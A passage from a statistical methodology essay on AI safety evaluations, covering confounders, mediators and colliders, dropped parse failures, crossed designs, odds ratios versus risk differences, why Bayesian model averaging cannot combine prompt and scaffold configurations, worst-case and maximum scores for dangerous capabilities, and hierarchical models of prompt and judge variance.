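If the column records response length, and both scaffolds received the same mix of requests, then B's responses are longer because B makes the model write more. Longer responses more often contain something harmful, so length is a mediator and the right answer is −12. A developer could truthfully report that B "had no effect on safety after controlling for length", although switching to B would produce 120 more unsafe responses in every 1,000.

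*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains such cases with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. If X is the treatment, Y the outcome and Z the covariate, then Z is a confounder in X ← Z → Y and a mediator in X → Z → Y. Adjusting for Z blocks the association that runs through it, which is spurious when Z is a confounder but part of the effect of X on Y when Z is a mediator.

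A collider is a variable Z that both X and Y affect (X → Z ← Y). It creates no association between X and Y until the analyst adjusts for it or selects cases by it. Suppose scaffolds A and B each give 900 safe answers to 1,000 requests, but the developer studies only the responses that a monitoring program flagged for review. The program flags every unsafe response, as well as responses with many tool calls. B uses more tools, so the program flags 450 of its safe responses and only 45 of A's. Among flagged responses, B is safe in 450 of 550 cases (82 percent) and A in 45 of 145 (31 percent). The selection alone makes B look about 51 points safer.

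Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a variable that came before the treatment can introduce bias, and that adjusting for one that came after it is sometimes safe, contrary to a common rule. In deployment logs, for example, a customer's support plan might depend on the size of its engineering team and the sensitivity of its business. Team size also influences the customer's choice of scaffold, and sensitivity also influences how risky its requests are. Comparing only customers on the same plan would create a link between team size and sensitivity, which could bias a comparison of scaffolds that was sound without the adjustment.

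In the other direction, adjusting for the time each response took does no harm if time reflects only the speed of the scaffold's software, though the estimate becomes less precise. But if time also reflects the number of reasoning steps, and those steps affect safety, then adjusting for time partly adjusts for a mediator. Cinelli and colleagues give a formula for how much of the effect survives when all of it runs through the mediator:

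(1 − r²) / (1 − s²r²)

If the correlation between the treatment and the mediator is 0.5, and the correlation between the mediator and its stand-in is 0.8, the adjusted estimate is 0.36/0.84, or 43 percent, of the true effect.

### One distribution, three causal stories

The simulation that Semken and Rossell use to argue for BMA has the same ambiguity as the column headed "length". The data come from two equations:

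z = x + e

y = bx + z + ε

The treatment x and the two error terms, e and ε, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

y = (b + 1)x + e + ε.

A regression of y on x alone therefore estimates b + 1, and a regression on both x and z estimates b. The median of these two estimates is b + 0.5. Semken and Rossell take b as the truth, which makes BMA right and the median wrong.

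They do not examine what z is, and their equations allow more than one possibility. If b = 0 and z is a confounder, then z comes first, with variance 2, and x = z/2 + u, where u has variance ½. Changing x while holding z fixed does not change y, so the true effect is 0.

If z is a mediator, x causes z. This is how the simulation generates its data. Raising x by one unit raises z by one unit, which raises y by one unit, so the total effect of x on y is 1.

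z could also be a collider, a variable that both x and y affect. Suppose y = x + v, where v has variance 2, and z = (x + y)/2 + w, where w has variance ½. The total effect of x on y is again 1, but none of it passes through z.

All three stories give x, y and z the same variances and covariances. Since the variables are normally distributed with mean 0, the joint distributions are identical.

| Role of z | True total effect of x | Error of the median (0.5) | Error of BMA (0) |
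|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Mediator | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Collider | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

No statistic calculated from x, y and z can distinguish these stories. Each regression fits equally well in all three, so its BIC and weight are the same. BMA gives more weight to the regression with z because z predicts y, and z predicts y just as well when it is a mediator or a collider. More data would only narrow BMA's posterior around 0, whichever story is true.

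For some purposes, 0 is also the right answer when z is a mediator. An engineer who can cap response length may want to know whether scaffold B would still be less safe if its responses were no longer than A's. That is a direct effect, and the regression with z estimates it as long as nothing unmeasured affects both z and y. If something does, such as the difficulty of the request, adjusting for z opens a collider path and biases the estimate of the direct effect too. A claim about the safety of the system as deployed is about the total effect, since users will receive the long responses.

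Semken and Rossell describe their results as conditional associations and warn that no method of aggregation can replace theory in choosing covariates. BMA's answer of 0 is a correct conditional association in every row of the table, and is wrong only if a reader takes it for the effect of changing x. That mistake is easy to make with their British analysis, because its covariates include how close teenagers feel to their parents. Closeness is a confounder if distant families drive teenagers online, but it is a mediator if heavy social media use pushes families apart, and adjusting for it would then hide some of the harm. An analyst who wants the total effect should set the prior probability of including a mediator to 0 rather than force it into every model.

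### Which specifications are equivalent

A specification curve has the same problem if it includes regressions with and without such a covariate. Short and colleagues borrowed their test of equivalence from Del Giudice and Gangestad's *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021). The test covers both the validity of the measures and the effect being estimated.

Differences in validity can be large in AI evaluations. An earlier version of Gringras's study used a keyword-based program to detect refusals. Its agreement with the judge model that replaced it was only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Using the program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Putting both scoring methods on one curve would make those findings look fragile, when the problem is that one method is worse.

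Del Giudice and Gangestad simulate a study of 300 people in which inflammation has a direct effect of 0.20 on depression, in standardized units. They then analyse the data as a careless user of the method might, using 19 ways of combining four blood markers, 16 sets of covariates and four rules for outliers, which makes 1,216 specifications. The estimates run from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01, and only 27 percent are significant. Imperfect markers would weaken the estimates somewhat in any case, but the largest problem is adjusting for fatigue, which in this simulation is a collider, meaning that both inflammation and depression cause it. Estimates that adjust for fatigue tend to be negative and the others tend to be positive, so the median falls near zero despite the real effect.

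They then remove every option they can show to be inferior. That leaves two ways of combining the markers and three outlier rules, or six specifications. Whether to include fatigue remains open, because the researchers in the example do not know if it is a collider or a mediator, and both causal models predict the same relations in the data. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore run two analyses of six specifications each, one for each model. This removes about 99 percent of the original specifications. A few unjustified options per decision can make most combinations unjustified. For example, if each of five decisions has three options, with one justified option in each, only 0.4 percent of the combinations are justified throughout.

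*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) turns this into a general procedure. The analyst draws each plausible causal diagram, a program lists every set of covariates that would identify the effect if that diagram were true, and each diagram gets its own curve. In data on whether union members earn more, the pooled estimates look unreliable, and one in five is negative. But under each of six diagrams, the estimate is positive and significant. Much of the apparent fragility came from an old disagreement about whether occupation is a cause or a result of union membership. In the hurricane study, the effect of feminine names stays weak under every diagram, so the earlier conclusion doesn't change.

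In a seventh diagram for the union data, occupation affects who joins a union and union membership then affects occupation, so the result is biased whether or not the analyst adjusts for occupation. Conversations with an AI system can have this structure, because a user's second message is partly a reaction to the system's first answer and also shapes the system's next answer.

Okubo also measures how much of the spread between estimates comes from disagreement between diagrams. In Semken and Rossell's simulation, all of the spread would come from this disagreement, because the mediator diagram permits only the regression without z and the confounder diagram only the regression with it. The measure can mislead when sampling noise alone makes the diagrams' estimates differ. In one of Okubo's simulations, the diagrams implied the same effect, but the measure still attributed about half of the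 spread to them in the typical data set. Okubo therefore advises reading the differences in effect size, with their uncertainty, before the percentage of spread attributed to the diagrams.

The difficulty of telling confounders from mediators also explains why critics and defenders of very large multiverses fail to answer each other's arguments. When Katrin Auspurg applied her rules for a justified model to one of the political science analyses by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, 1,152 of 92,160 specifications passed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that leaving out a variable can cause bias just as including a bad one can, and that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested". Okubo thinks both sides are partly right. Anyone can check a rule about samples or outcome measures, but no one can apply the rule against adjusting for results of the treatment until someone identifies those variables,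 and the data don't contain that information. Okubo adds that Slez and Young, in their dispute over weighting models by fit, assumed that all the models estimated the same coefficient.

Other researchers still want a single number. *Which Covariates to Adjust for?* (2025) proposes combining the plausible sets of covariates into one credible estimate when neither tests nor expert knowledge can settle which set is valid. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) requires specifications to share an estimand before they can be compared.

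Rohrer and colleagues expect undecidable cases to be common in social science, where researchers often don't know the underlying causal model. AI testers usually know more about it because they build the test themselves. They know that the question, prompt and temperature were fixed before the scaffold ran, and that the tool calls, response length, refusals and parse failures came afterwards. In a controlled test, a curve for the total effect of a scaffold can vary which of the earlier variables it adjusts for, but should not adjust for any of the later ones. Logs of real use are harder to analyze because users and engineers choose which setup handles each request.

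### Dropping responses is also an adjustment

An analyst who never puts parse failures into a regression can still adjust for them by deleting the unreadable responses. Gringras reports both treatments for the multiple-choice benchmarks. Three comparisons with direct use show how the choice can matter:

| Model and scaffold | Parse failures, direct | Parse failures, scaffold | Effect if failures count as unsafe | Effect if failures are dropped | Range of possible effects |
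|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, map-reduce | 0.3% | 5.7% | −14.7 | −10.7 | −15.0 to −9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct | 1.0% | 3.4% | −1.6 | +0.6 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, map-reduce | 3.2% | 1.1% | −23.1 | −25.0 | −26.4 to −22.1 |

The effects are in percentage points. The last column, calculated from Gringras's rates, shows how far the result could move if every unreadable answer on one side was safe and every one on the other was unsafe. Map-reduce lowers the scores of Opus and DeepSeek whatever those answers contained. For Gemini under ReAct, nobody can tell the direction of the effect without recovering the unreadable answers.

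Dropping unreadable answers helps whichever configuration produces more of them. With Opus, map-reduce produced more than direct use did, so dropping them makes the scaffold look less harmful. With DeepSeek, it produced fewer, so dropping them makes the scaffold look more harmful. Dropping these answers instead of keeping them changes the result by more than 2 points in only 2 of the 18 comparisons of a model and scaffold with direct use, but a developer could easily highlight one of those two.

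Dropping unreadable answers also means that the two sides no longer face the same questions. Cinelli and colleagues discuss a well-known paradox in epidemiology with the same structure. Babies of smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. A plausible reason is that smoking is one cause of low birth weight and the others, such as birth defects, are more dangerous. Among small babies, the children of smokers are therefore being compared with an unusually sick group. Similarly, a model used directly may give unreadable answers mainly when a question confuses it, while a scaffold may also garble answers to easy questions. Dropping the unreadable answers would then remove mostly hard questions from the direct results and a wider mix from the scaffolded results.

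Counting every failure as unsafe keeps all the questions on both sides of the comparison. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. To find out how safe the unreadable responses were, it is more useful to improve the parser or use the range in the last column than to drop those responses.

Gemini's failures also show how an elicitation choice can cause the problem. The protocol allowed scaffolds 2,048 tokens, but a configuration error set the limit to 1,024 for everything. Gemini's calls went through three services, and the failure rate was 3.0 percent on OpenRouter, where the lower limit applied, and 0.6 percent on each of the other two, both run by Google. When Gringras left Gemini out, the average effect of ReAct shrank from −0.8 to −0.4 points and was no longer significant. Part of ReAct's apparent effect may therefore have come from answers cut off by the token limit.

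Even the main results involve some selection of this kind. Following a rule registered in advance, Gringras excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the output limit. These were 1 percent of the planned records, far too few to explain the 7.3-point effect of map-reduce. Excluding them could matter for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold, whose effects are only 0.8 points, if the empty responses were concentrated in particular configurations.

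Refusals raise the same issue, with higher stakes. Llama 4 refused 94.4 percent of the 125 harmful requests in XSTest when asked directly and 83.2 percent under map-reduce, so the number it failed to refuse rose from 7 to 21. Suppose a developer excludes refusals, measures how often the remaining responses contain usable instructions, and finds them in 5 of the 7 direct responses and 9 of the 21 map-reduce responses. The share falls from 71 to 43 percent, so the scaffold appears to make the model safer even though the number of dangerous answers rises from 5 to 9.

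Splitting the results by something the scaffold produced is no safer than dropping them. Compared with direct use, map-reduce made answers 6.2 points more sycophantic on items where the sub-questions carried the user's personal details, and 4.3 points less sycophantic on the rest. Gringras warns against attributing this difference to the details, because the scaffold's output determines which group each item falls into.

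### What a crossed design can separate

Confounding is much easier to prevent than to correct. Suppose a detailed prompt raises the safe rate by 5 points under any scaffold. If a tester uses it for 80 percent of scaffold A's runs and 20 percent of B's, A gains 4 points on average and B gains 1, so the prompt alone makes B look 3 points worse. In a fully crossed design, the tester runs every scaffold with every prompt on every question. Both scaffolds then gain 2.5 points, and these gains cancel when the tester subtracts one average from the other.

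Prompts and questions cannot be confounders in such a design, because they do not influence which scaffold runs. Adjusting for the prompt or the question's topic can make the estimate more precise, but the estimate is unbiased without it. If the detailed prompt helps scaffold A more than scaffold B, the subtraction gives the average effect over the prompts in the test, and the tester should also report the effect for each prompt.

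Gringras's study is crossed in this way. Removing the mislabelled Gemini records later did not unbalance the comparison between scaffolds, because the same 500 questions were dropped from all four configurations. But crossing separates only the effects of factors that the tester varies independently. Each scaffold in the study came with its own internal instructions, so the estimated effects combine those of its architecture and its instructions, and we can't tell how much is due to the architecture. Similarly, if one scaffold had run mostly through one hosting service, the design would not have separated the host's effect from the scaffold's.

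Published safety results are often at the opposite extreme, because each developer tests its own model in its own scaffold. Suppose developer 1 reports a safe rate of 92 percent and developer 2 reports 86 percent on the same questions. The 6-point gap is the difference between the models plus the difference between the scaffolds:

(m₁ − m₂) + (s₁ − s₂) = 6

The models might differ by 6 points and the scaffolds by nothing, or the other way round. Developer 1's model might also be 4 points worse, with a scaffold that is 10 points better. All three possibilities fit the data perfectly. In a regression, the column that identifies the model and the column that identifies the scaffold are identical, so holding one constant leaves no variation in the other, however many questions are added.

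BMA would conceal the problem. A regression with only a model effect and one with only a scaffold effect fit the data equally well and have the same number of parameters. With equal prior probabilities they get equal weights, and the averaged effect of the scaffold is ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3 points. These weights come entirely from the prior, so if the analyst had considered the scaffold explanation twice as likely beforehand, the result would have been 4 points.

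A new run can separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, which no adjustment can do. If developer 1's model scores 88 percent in developer 2's scaffold, then the change of scaffold lowers that model's score by 4 points, and the two models differ by 2 points in the same scaffold. Measuring how developer 1's scaffold affects developer 2's model requires a fourth run, unless the analyst assumes that scaffolds affect all models alike. That assumption would have been badly wrong in Gringras's study, where map-reduce hurt Opus and slightly helped Llama.

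### Odds ratios move even without confounding

Even in a crossed design, some estimates are not comparable, because adding a covariate can change an odds ratio although the covariate is perfectly balanced between the scaffolds and there is no bias.

Suppose a test consists half of easy requests and half of hard ones, and both scaffolds answer all of them. Scaffold A answers 90 percent of the easy requests safely and 50 percent of the hard ones. Scaffold B multiplies the odds of a safe answer by 0.25 in both groups:

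| | Safe under A | Safe under B | Odds ratio | Risk difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 90.0% | 69.2% | 0.25 | −20.8 |
| Hard requests | 50.0% | 20.0% | 0.25 | −30.0 |
| All requests | 70.0% | 44.6% | 0.35 | −25.4 |

For the easy requests, the odds fall from 9 to 2.25, which is a safe rate of 2.25/3.25, or 69.2 percent. For the hard ones, they fall from 1 to 0.25, a rate of 20 percent. The pooled rate, a plain average of the two groups' rates, falls from 70 to 44.6 percent, so the pooled odds fall from 2.33 to 0.81. The pooled odds ratio is therefore about 0.35, although it is 0.25 in each group. A logistic regression that includes difficulty correctly estimates 0.25, the change in odds for requests of the same difficulty. One that leaves difficulty out correctly estimates 0.35, the change in odds for the test as a whole.

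The same thing happens in real results. Gringras's odds ratio of 0.64 for map-reduce comes from a regression that adjusts for the model and the benchmark. The overall safe rates give an unadjusted odds ratio of about 0.69. Confounding can explain almost none of the gap, because the configurations were tested on almost exactly the same questions.

On a specification curve that plots odds ratios, regressions with more covariates therefore tend to show larger effects, and a reader may mistake this for sensitivity to the analyst's choices. A critic who wants the effect of a scaffold to look large can pick the regression with the most covariates. Averaging the odds ratios with BMA weights doesn't help, because the average would mix two different quantities.

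Risk differences avoid this problem. The pooled difference of −25.4 points is exactly the average of −20.8 and −30.0, because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences. Odds don't have this property. An analyst who needs a logistic regression can still get a risk difference from it:

1. Fit the regression with the scaffold and the chosen covariates.
2. Use it to predict the probability of a safe answer to every request in the test, first as if scaffold A had handled them all and then as if B had.
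3. Average each set of predictions and subtract the average for A from the average for B.

In the example, this gives −25.4 points whether or not the regression includes difficulty. Any remaining spread between such estimates comes from real differences between the specifications, such as confounding or a poor fit.

Risk differences are therefore the better scale for comparing specifications, on two conditions. Each specification has to average over the same mix of requests, because a test with more hard requests would give a larger difference here. The analyst should also report both rates, because for rare harms a difference of only 0.1 percentage points can mean a doubling, from 1 to 2 dangerous answers per 1,000.

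## Why prompts and scaffolds are not rival models

BMA weighs competing explanations of data that already exist. A configuration is a way of producing data, so BMA cannot meaningfully combine results from different configurations, even when risk differences put them on one scale. If an analyst called each of 30 configurations a model, calculated its marginal likelihood and reported the weighted average as the system's safety score, the software would run without an error, but the score would be meaningless.

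### Different data, different questions

Posterior model probabilities are comparable only if every model is fitted to the same data. *Model Comparison and Hierarchical Modeling* quotes the psychologist John Kruschke on models that "compete to describe the same set of data". The study of the European Central Bank by Feldkircher and colleagues meets this condition. Choosing among its 45 measures of the bank's language resembles choosing a prompt, because a researcher would normally pick one or two and ignore the rest. But every regression has the same outcome, a series of inflation forecasts, so the forecasts can provide evidence for one measure over another. The analysis kept two of five measures of tone and policy stance and rejected the other three, including a dictionary made for financial texts.

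Rival models must explain the same data, but each prompt produces its own. Suppose prompt A produces the responses y_A and prompt B produces y_B. An analyst who models the success rate under each prompt can calculate the probability of y_A under A and of y_B under B. To compare A with B as explanations, Bayes' rule would also need the probability of y_A under B, which prompt B doesn't provide. The textbook section *A few cautionary notes* warns that information criteria such as the BIC are not comparable across studies, and suggests recalculating them for a model borrowed from elsewhere. That works for a regression, which an analyst can refit to new data, but a prompt can't be refitted to another prompt's responses. Stacking also fails, because it needs every model to predict the same withheld observation. Even two judges marking the same responses are not rival models, since each produces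 its own set of verdicts.

BMA also assumes that one of the models generated all the data, but no configuration is the true one that the others approximate. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe two medical services built on the same AI model. One passes on the model's first reply to a question about a drug interaction. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Both behaviours are real. Vishwarupe and colleagues define behaviour as a function of the model, the scaffolding around it (including the prompt) and the context of use, so changing the scaffold changes the quantity being measured.

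Models don't have to be true to be useful, which is a reasonable defence of BMA for imperfect regressions but not for prompts. Steel treats prior probabilities as beliefs about which models are useful proxies for the process that generated the data, and *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) reads a posterior probability as the chance that a model is the most useful one on the list. But each prompt configuration has its own process, so there is no common process for the configurations to approximate. Economic forecasts do have a common target, such as next year's inflation, but even there the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) doubts that BMA is the right framework, because there is almost never a true model.

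### What the weights would reward

An invented example shows what happens if an analyst weights configurations anyway. Configuration 1 gives 190 safe responses to 200 requests and configuration 2 gives 150. In each case the analyst assumes an unknown safe rate θ, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible beforehand. The marginal likelihood of a particular record of k safe responses in n is

∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = 1 / ((n + 1) C(n, k)),

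where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for configuration 1 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵⁰ for configuration 2. With equal prior probabilities, configuration 1 gets about 2 × 10³¹ times the weight. The "average" of 95 and 75 percent is then about 95 percent, and the worse result has vanished.

Configuration 1 gets the most weight only because its outcomes are more uniform and therefore easier to predict. A configuration with 10 safe responses in 200 would get the same weight as the one with 190, so the rule can favor a bad score as easily as a good one. Gringras found that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy in 32.2 to 50.2 percent of answers, depending on the scaffold. Nearly all the weight would go to the scaffold that scored 32.2 percent, because that score is furthest from 50 percent.

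Smaller tests also get more weight, since a short record is more probable than a long one. A configuration with 15 safe responses in 20 would get about 10¹³ times the weight of the one with 190 in 200. A developer could make almost any configuration's score dominate the average by testing that configuration on fewer requests.

The weights also depend on how the analyst records the results. If the data are just the totals, 190 and 150, each total has a marginal likelihood of 1/201, so the ratio between the two configurations changes from 2 × 10³¹ to 1. This choice makes no difference when rival models describe the same data, because C(n, k) is the same for all of them and cancels out.

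BMA favors uniformity even when the hypotheses share the same data, though less strongly. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) considers points on a plane that belong to a class if they lie inside at least two of three circles, and treats each circle as a hypothesis about the class. An equal vote among the circles classifies every point correctly, but BMA shifts its weight to the most homogeneous circle and becomes less accurate as the data grow. Minka calls BMA "soft model selection" because its weights represent uncertainty about which single hypothesis is right and are not meant for combining several.

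### Regressions that share the data

An analyst can use BMA properly here by pooling the responses from all configurations into one data set, with columns that record the prompt, scaffold and AI model behind each response. The rival models are regressions that differ in which of these columns they include and whether they include interactions between them. An interaction means the effect of one choice depends on another, as when a scaffold helps one AI model and harms another. Every regression is fitted to the same responses, so the weights are meaningful.

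The opposite effects of map-reduce on sycophancy in Opus and Llama make a good test case. Each model answered 500 questions directly and the same 500 under map-reduce, which gives 2,000 answers. Three regressions can be fitted to them (the BIC values are calculated from Gringras's published rates, treating the answers as independent):

| Regression | BIC | Effect on Opus (points) | Effect on Llama (points) |
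|---|---|---|---|
| AI model only | 2,377.7 | 0 | 0 |
| AI model and scaffold | 2,385.1 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| AI model, scaffold and their interaction | 2,307.4 | −16.8 | +18.8 |

The regression with the interaction is 70 points better than its nearest rival, so the odds in its favour are about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1. BMA's averaged effects therefore remain separate, as they should, at −16.8 points for Opus and +18.8 for Llama.

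The rest of the study supports this. Letting each scaffold's effect vary across the six AI models adds 15 parameters, which carry a BIC penalty of about 165 points. Gringras's test statistic for those interactions, a rough measure of how much they improve the fit, is 493. For interactions between scaffolds and benchmarks, the penalty is about 99 and the statistic is 938. Both statistics are well above the penalties, so an analyst who averaged over regressions would end up with separate estimates for each configuration. This is consistent with Gringras's conclusion that each configuration needs its own test.

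This works only with enough data. If the sycophancy test had used 50 questions and given the same percentages, the interaction would no longer have improved the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. The regression with no scaffold effect would have received about 70 percent of the weight, and the averaged loss for Opus would have shrunk from 16.8 points to about 4. A developer with a small test could then report that BMA found little effect of the scaffold. The analyst should check the separate estimates and their intervals before trusting the average. Partial pooling, which adjusts each estimate using data from similar configurations, is a gentler way to handle small samples.

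Even with plenty of data, BMA needs further weights to combine separate estimates into a single headline number. Semken and Rossell's coding produces an average effect that weights each group by its share of the sample. Gringras's pooled rates are weighted the same way, so BBQ and TruthfulQA, which have more questions, count for more than the other two benchmarks. If all four counted equally, map-reduce would lower the safe rate by 4.7 points instead of 7.3. The difference comes from the number of questions in each benchmark, which is unrelated to how much each kind of harm matters.

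### Three ways to choose the weights

Suppose a company wants to know whether Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 better resists sycophancy. Gringras reports these percentages of non-sycophantic answers:

| AI model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |

The company could weight the configurations by how often it expects to use them, weight them equally, or look only at the worst one. The two patterns of use below are invented:

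| Weights | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service: 70% direct, 10% each scaffold | 47.3 | 43.0 | Opus, by 4.2 points |
| Document service: 70% map-reduce, 10% each of the others | 37.2 | 45.0 | GPT-5.2, by 7.8 |
| Equal weights | 44.7 | 43.9 | Too close to call |
| Worst case | 32.2 | 41.6 | GPT-5.2, by 9.4 |

The 0.8-point lead under equal weights is smaller than its standard error, which is about 1.6 points if the answers are independent. All four rows use the same scores, but each addresses a different question, so no further testing could show which row is right.

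Weighting configurations by expected use suits a claim about how often people will encounter the behaviour. Readers with different needs can also recalculate the result using their own weights. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents a leaderboard on which users choose which kinds of prompt to emphasize. But outsiders rarely know how a developer's customers use a system, and usage can change after release. A developer that supplies its own usage figures should publish them with the score for each configuration. Expected use is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker will look for the configuration that works.

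An equally weighted average depends on which configurations the tester happened to include. In the example, dropping map-reduce would turn a near-tie into a clear lead for Opus, with 48.8 percent to GPT-5.2's 43.2. Adding three slight variations of map-reduce instead would put GPT-5.2 ahead. *TREAT* (2025), a test of models that write and review code, averages scores over several prompts and argues that this is more reliable than using one. Averaging is certainly better than publishing only the best prompt's score, but a user who has to choose a prompt also needs to know how much the results vary between prompts. In the test of finding security flaws, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked ten places lower with one prompt than with another.

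The worst case suits claims that a system stays safe however people run it, because an average can hide a severe failure in one setup. For instance, DeepSeek V3.2 gave biased answers to 2.7 percent of BBQ's ambiguous questions when asked directly, but 28.9 percent under map-reduce. The same idea applies to repeated attempts. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) has each model answer 60 clinical cases ten times and averages the lowest of k scores for each case. If a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each case safely on each independent attempt, it will answer only about 35 percent of cases (0.9¹⁰) safely all ten times.

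The lowest of several noisy scores is too low on average, just as the best of 20 is too high. If four configurations were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2.2 points, the lowest would average about 2.3 points below the true score. Noise can't explain Opus's drop to 32.2 percent, but it could easily explain why GPT-5.2 did slightly worse under ReAct than when asked directly. Retesting the lowest-scoring configuration on new questions removes this bias. Adding configurations can't raise the worst score, so a developer can still improve its result by leaving out one it expects to score badly.

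### Why a dangerous capability calls for the maximum

For dangerous capabilities, the worst case for safety is the highest score. The claim "The model cannot plan a cyberattack without expert help" covers every configuration an attacker could plausibly use, so a single configuration that works refutes it. Suppose five configurations solve 2, 4, 6, 20 and 45 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The median is 6 percent, but an attacker who tries all five will keep the one that solves 45 percent.

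The median is also easy to push down. If the developer adds four weak configurations that solve 1, 1, 2 and 3 percent, the median falls from 6 to 3 percent, although the model is as capable as before. The maximum stays at 45 percent because adding configurations can't lower it. This makes the maximum a much better statistic when the developer wants a low score.

Recent guidance supports this choice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to match the summary statistic to their objective, such as mean accuracy for typical performance or worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It says evaluators measuring the upper limit of a capability may have to adjust the prompt over successive runs so that the model refuses less often or understands the task better. It also notes that reasoning models generally perform better with more effort,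 and that the number of attempts affects the score. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, which matters if an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked.

The network doesn't call for maximum performance for every purpose. If the claim is about ordinary use, elicitation should reproduce ordinary conditions. *ERGO* (2025), a study of long conversations with language models, reports separate measures for such questions: the average score, the 90th percentile for peak capability, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles for unreliability. It ran each task only three times, so its 90th percentile is close to the best of three runs, and a determined attacker would search far more than that.

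The maximum may be too pessimistic, because a team of specialists with months to spare may find a configuration that no real attacker could. The strongest elicitation therefore has to be credible for the threat in question. The tester should state whose abilities the test is meant to match, and with what budget, tools and number of attempts. The tester should leave safeguards on if the claim concerns a hosted product whose users can't remove them, and turn them off if it concerns a model whose weights anyone can download. The tester should also read the transcripts of successful runs, because a model that found the answers online has not shown the capability.

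Holding back tasks for the final score matters here too, but that score then rests on fewer tasks. If the tester holds back 50 of 200 tasks, a score of 45 percent on those 50 has a margin of error of about 14 points. The network says the absolute number of items held back matters more than the percentage. Its document leaves most questions about agents to other guidance, although hacking tests often use agents and their results depend heavily on the scaffold.

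The maximum score across the prompts and scaffolds tried is a lower bound on what the model can do, because an untried configuration may do better. A low maximum is strong evidence of inability only if the search was long and competent, so a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability should include a record of the search.

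## Treating prompts, judges and items as samples

A maximum suits a claim about what an attacker could get out of a system. Many safety claims are instead about ordinary use, where another equally reasonable prompt or judge might have given a different score. A hierarchical model quantifies this uncertainty by treating the tested prompts, judges and items as draws from wider populations. It estimates how much scores vary within each population and widens the interval around the result accordingly.

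### Questions as a sample

The simplest version treats only the questions as a sample from a larger population. NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), develops the distinction between benchmark accuracy (on the fixed questions) and generalized accuracy (on all similar questions).

Suppose two systems each score 50 percent on 100 questions. System 1 always answers the same 50 correctly and fails the rest, while system 2 has an even chance on every question. System 1 scores exactly 50 percent every time the benchmark is rerun, so its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error. System 2's score varies between runs with a standard error of 5 points. The standard error of generalized accuracy is about 5 points for both systems, because a fresh set of questions could contain more of the kind that system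 1 fails.

The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, which gives 5 points in both cases. NIST explains that this formula is valid for generalized accuracy but tends to give too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, a type of hierarchical regression that can handle right-or-wrong outcomes. The accuracy estimates hardly changed and the intervals for generalized accuracy became narrower, but this method requires more assumptions about the data.

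These regressions also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent on each question but varied more from one question to the next. Rerunning a question averages out only the inconsistency, so new questions would help more than repeated runs on the table problems.

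### Why more items cannot rescue a single prompt

The same reasoning extends to prompts and judges. A simple model of the score for item i under prompt p, as marked by judge j, is

y_ipj = μ + a_i + b_p + c_j + e_ipj

Here μ is the average over all the items, prompts and judges in the populations. The terms a_i, b_p and c_j describe how far a particular item, prompt or judge moves the score from that average, and e_ipj is everything else. Each term has a mean of zero and its own variance. If the tester runs every combination of n_i items, n_p prompts and n_j judges, the variance of the average score is

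σ_a²/n_i + σ_b²/n_p + σ_c²/n_j + σ_e²/(n_i n_p n_j).

Adding items shrinks only the first and last terms. Suppose a system gives safe answers 90 percent of the time, so single results have a standard deviation of 30 points (√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3). Prompts have a standard deviation of 4 points and judges of 3. With one prompt and one judge, the standard errors are as follows:

| Items | Standard error counting items only (points) | Full standard error (points) | How often the items-only 95% interval contains μ |
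|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 21% |
| 20,000 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 7% |

As items are added, the items-only interval narrows around the score for that one prompt and judge rather than around μ. With five prompts and three judges, 200 items would be enough to bring the full standard error down to 3.3 points or less.

A claim that a system refuses 98 percent of harmful requests is more sensitive to the choice of prompts and judges than a comparison between systems is. In a crossed design, where every system is tested with the same prompts and judges, their shared effects cancel out of the comparison and only interactions remain, as when a judge is strict with one system and lenient with the other.

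This way of splitting up error comes from educational testing, where a pupil's mark depends partly on the examiner and the questions. In generalizability theory, a first study estimates the variance from each source. A "decision study" then uses those estimates to calculate whether adding items, prompts or judges would narrow the interval most.

### Partial pooling and small samples

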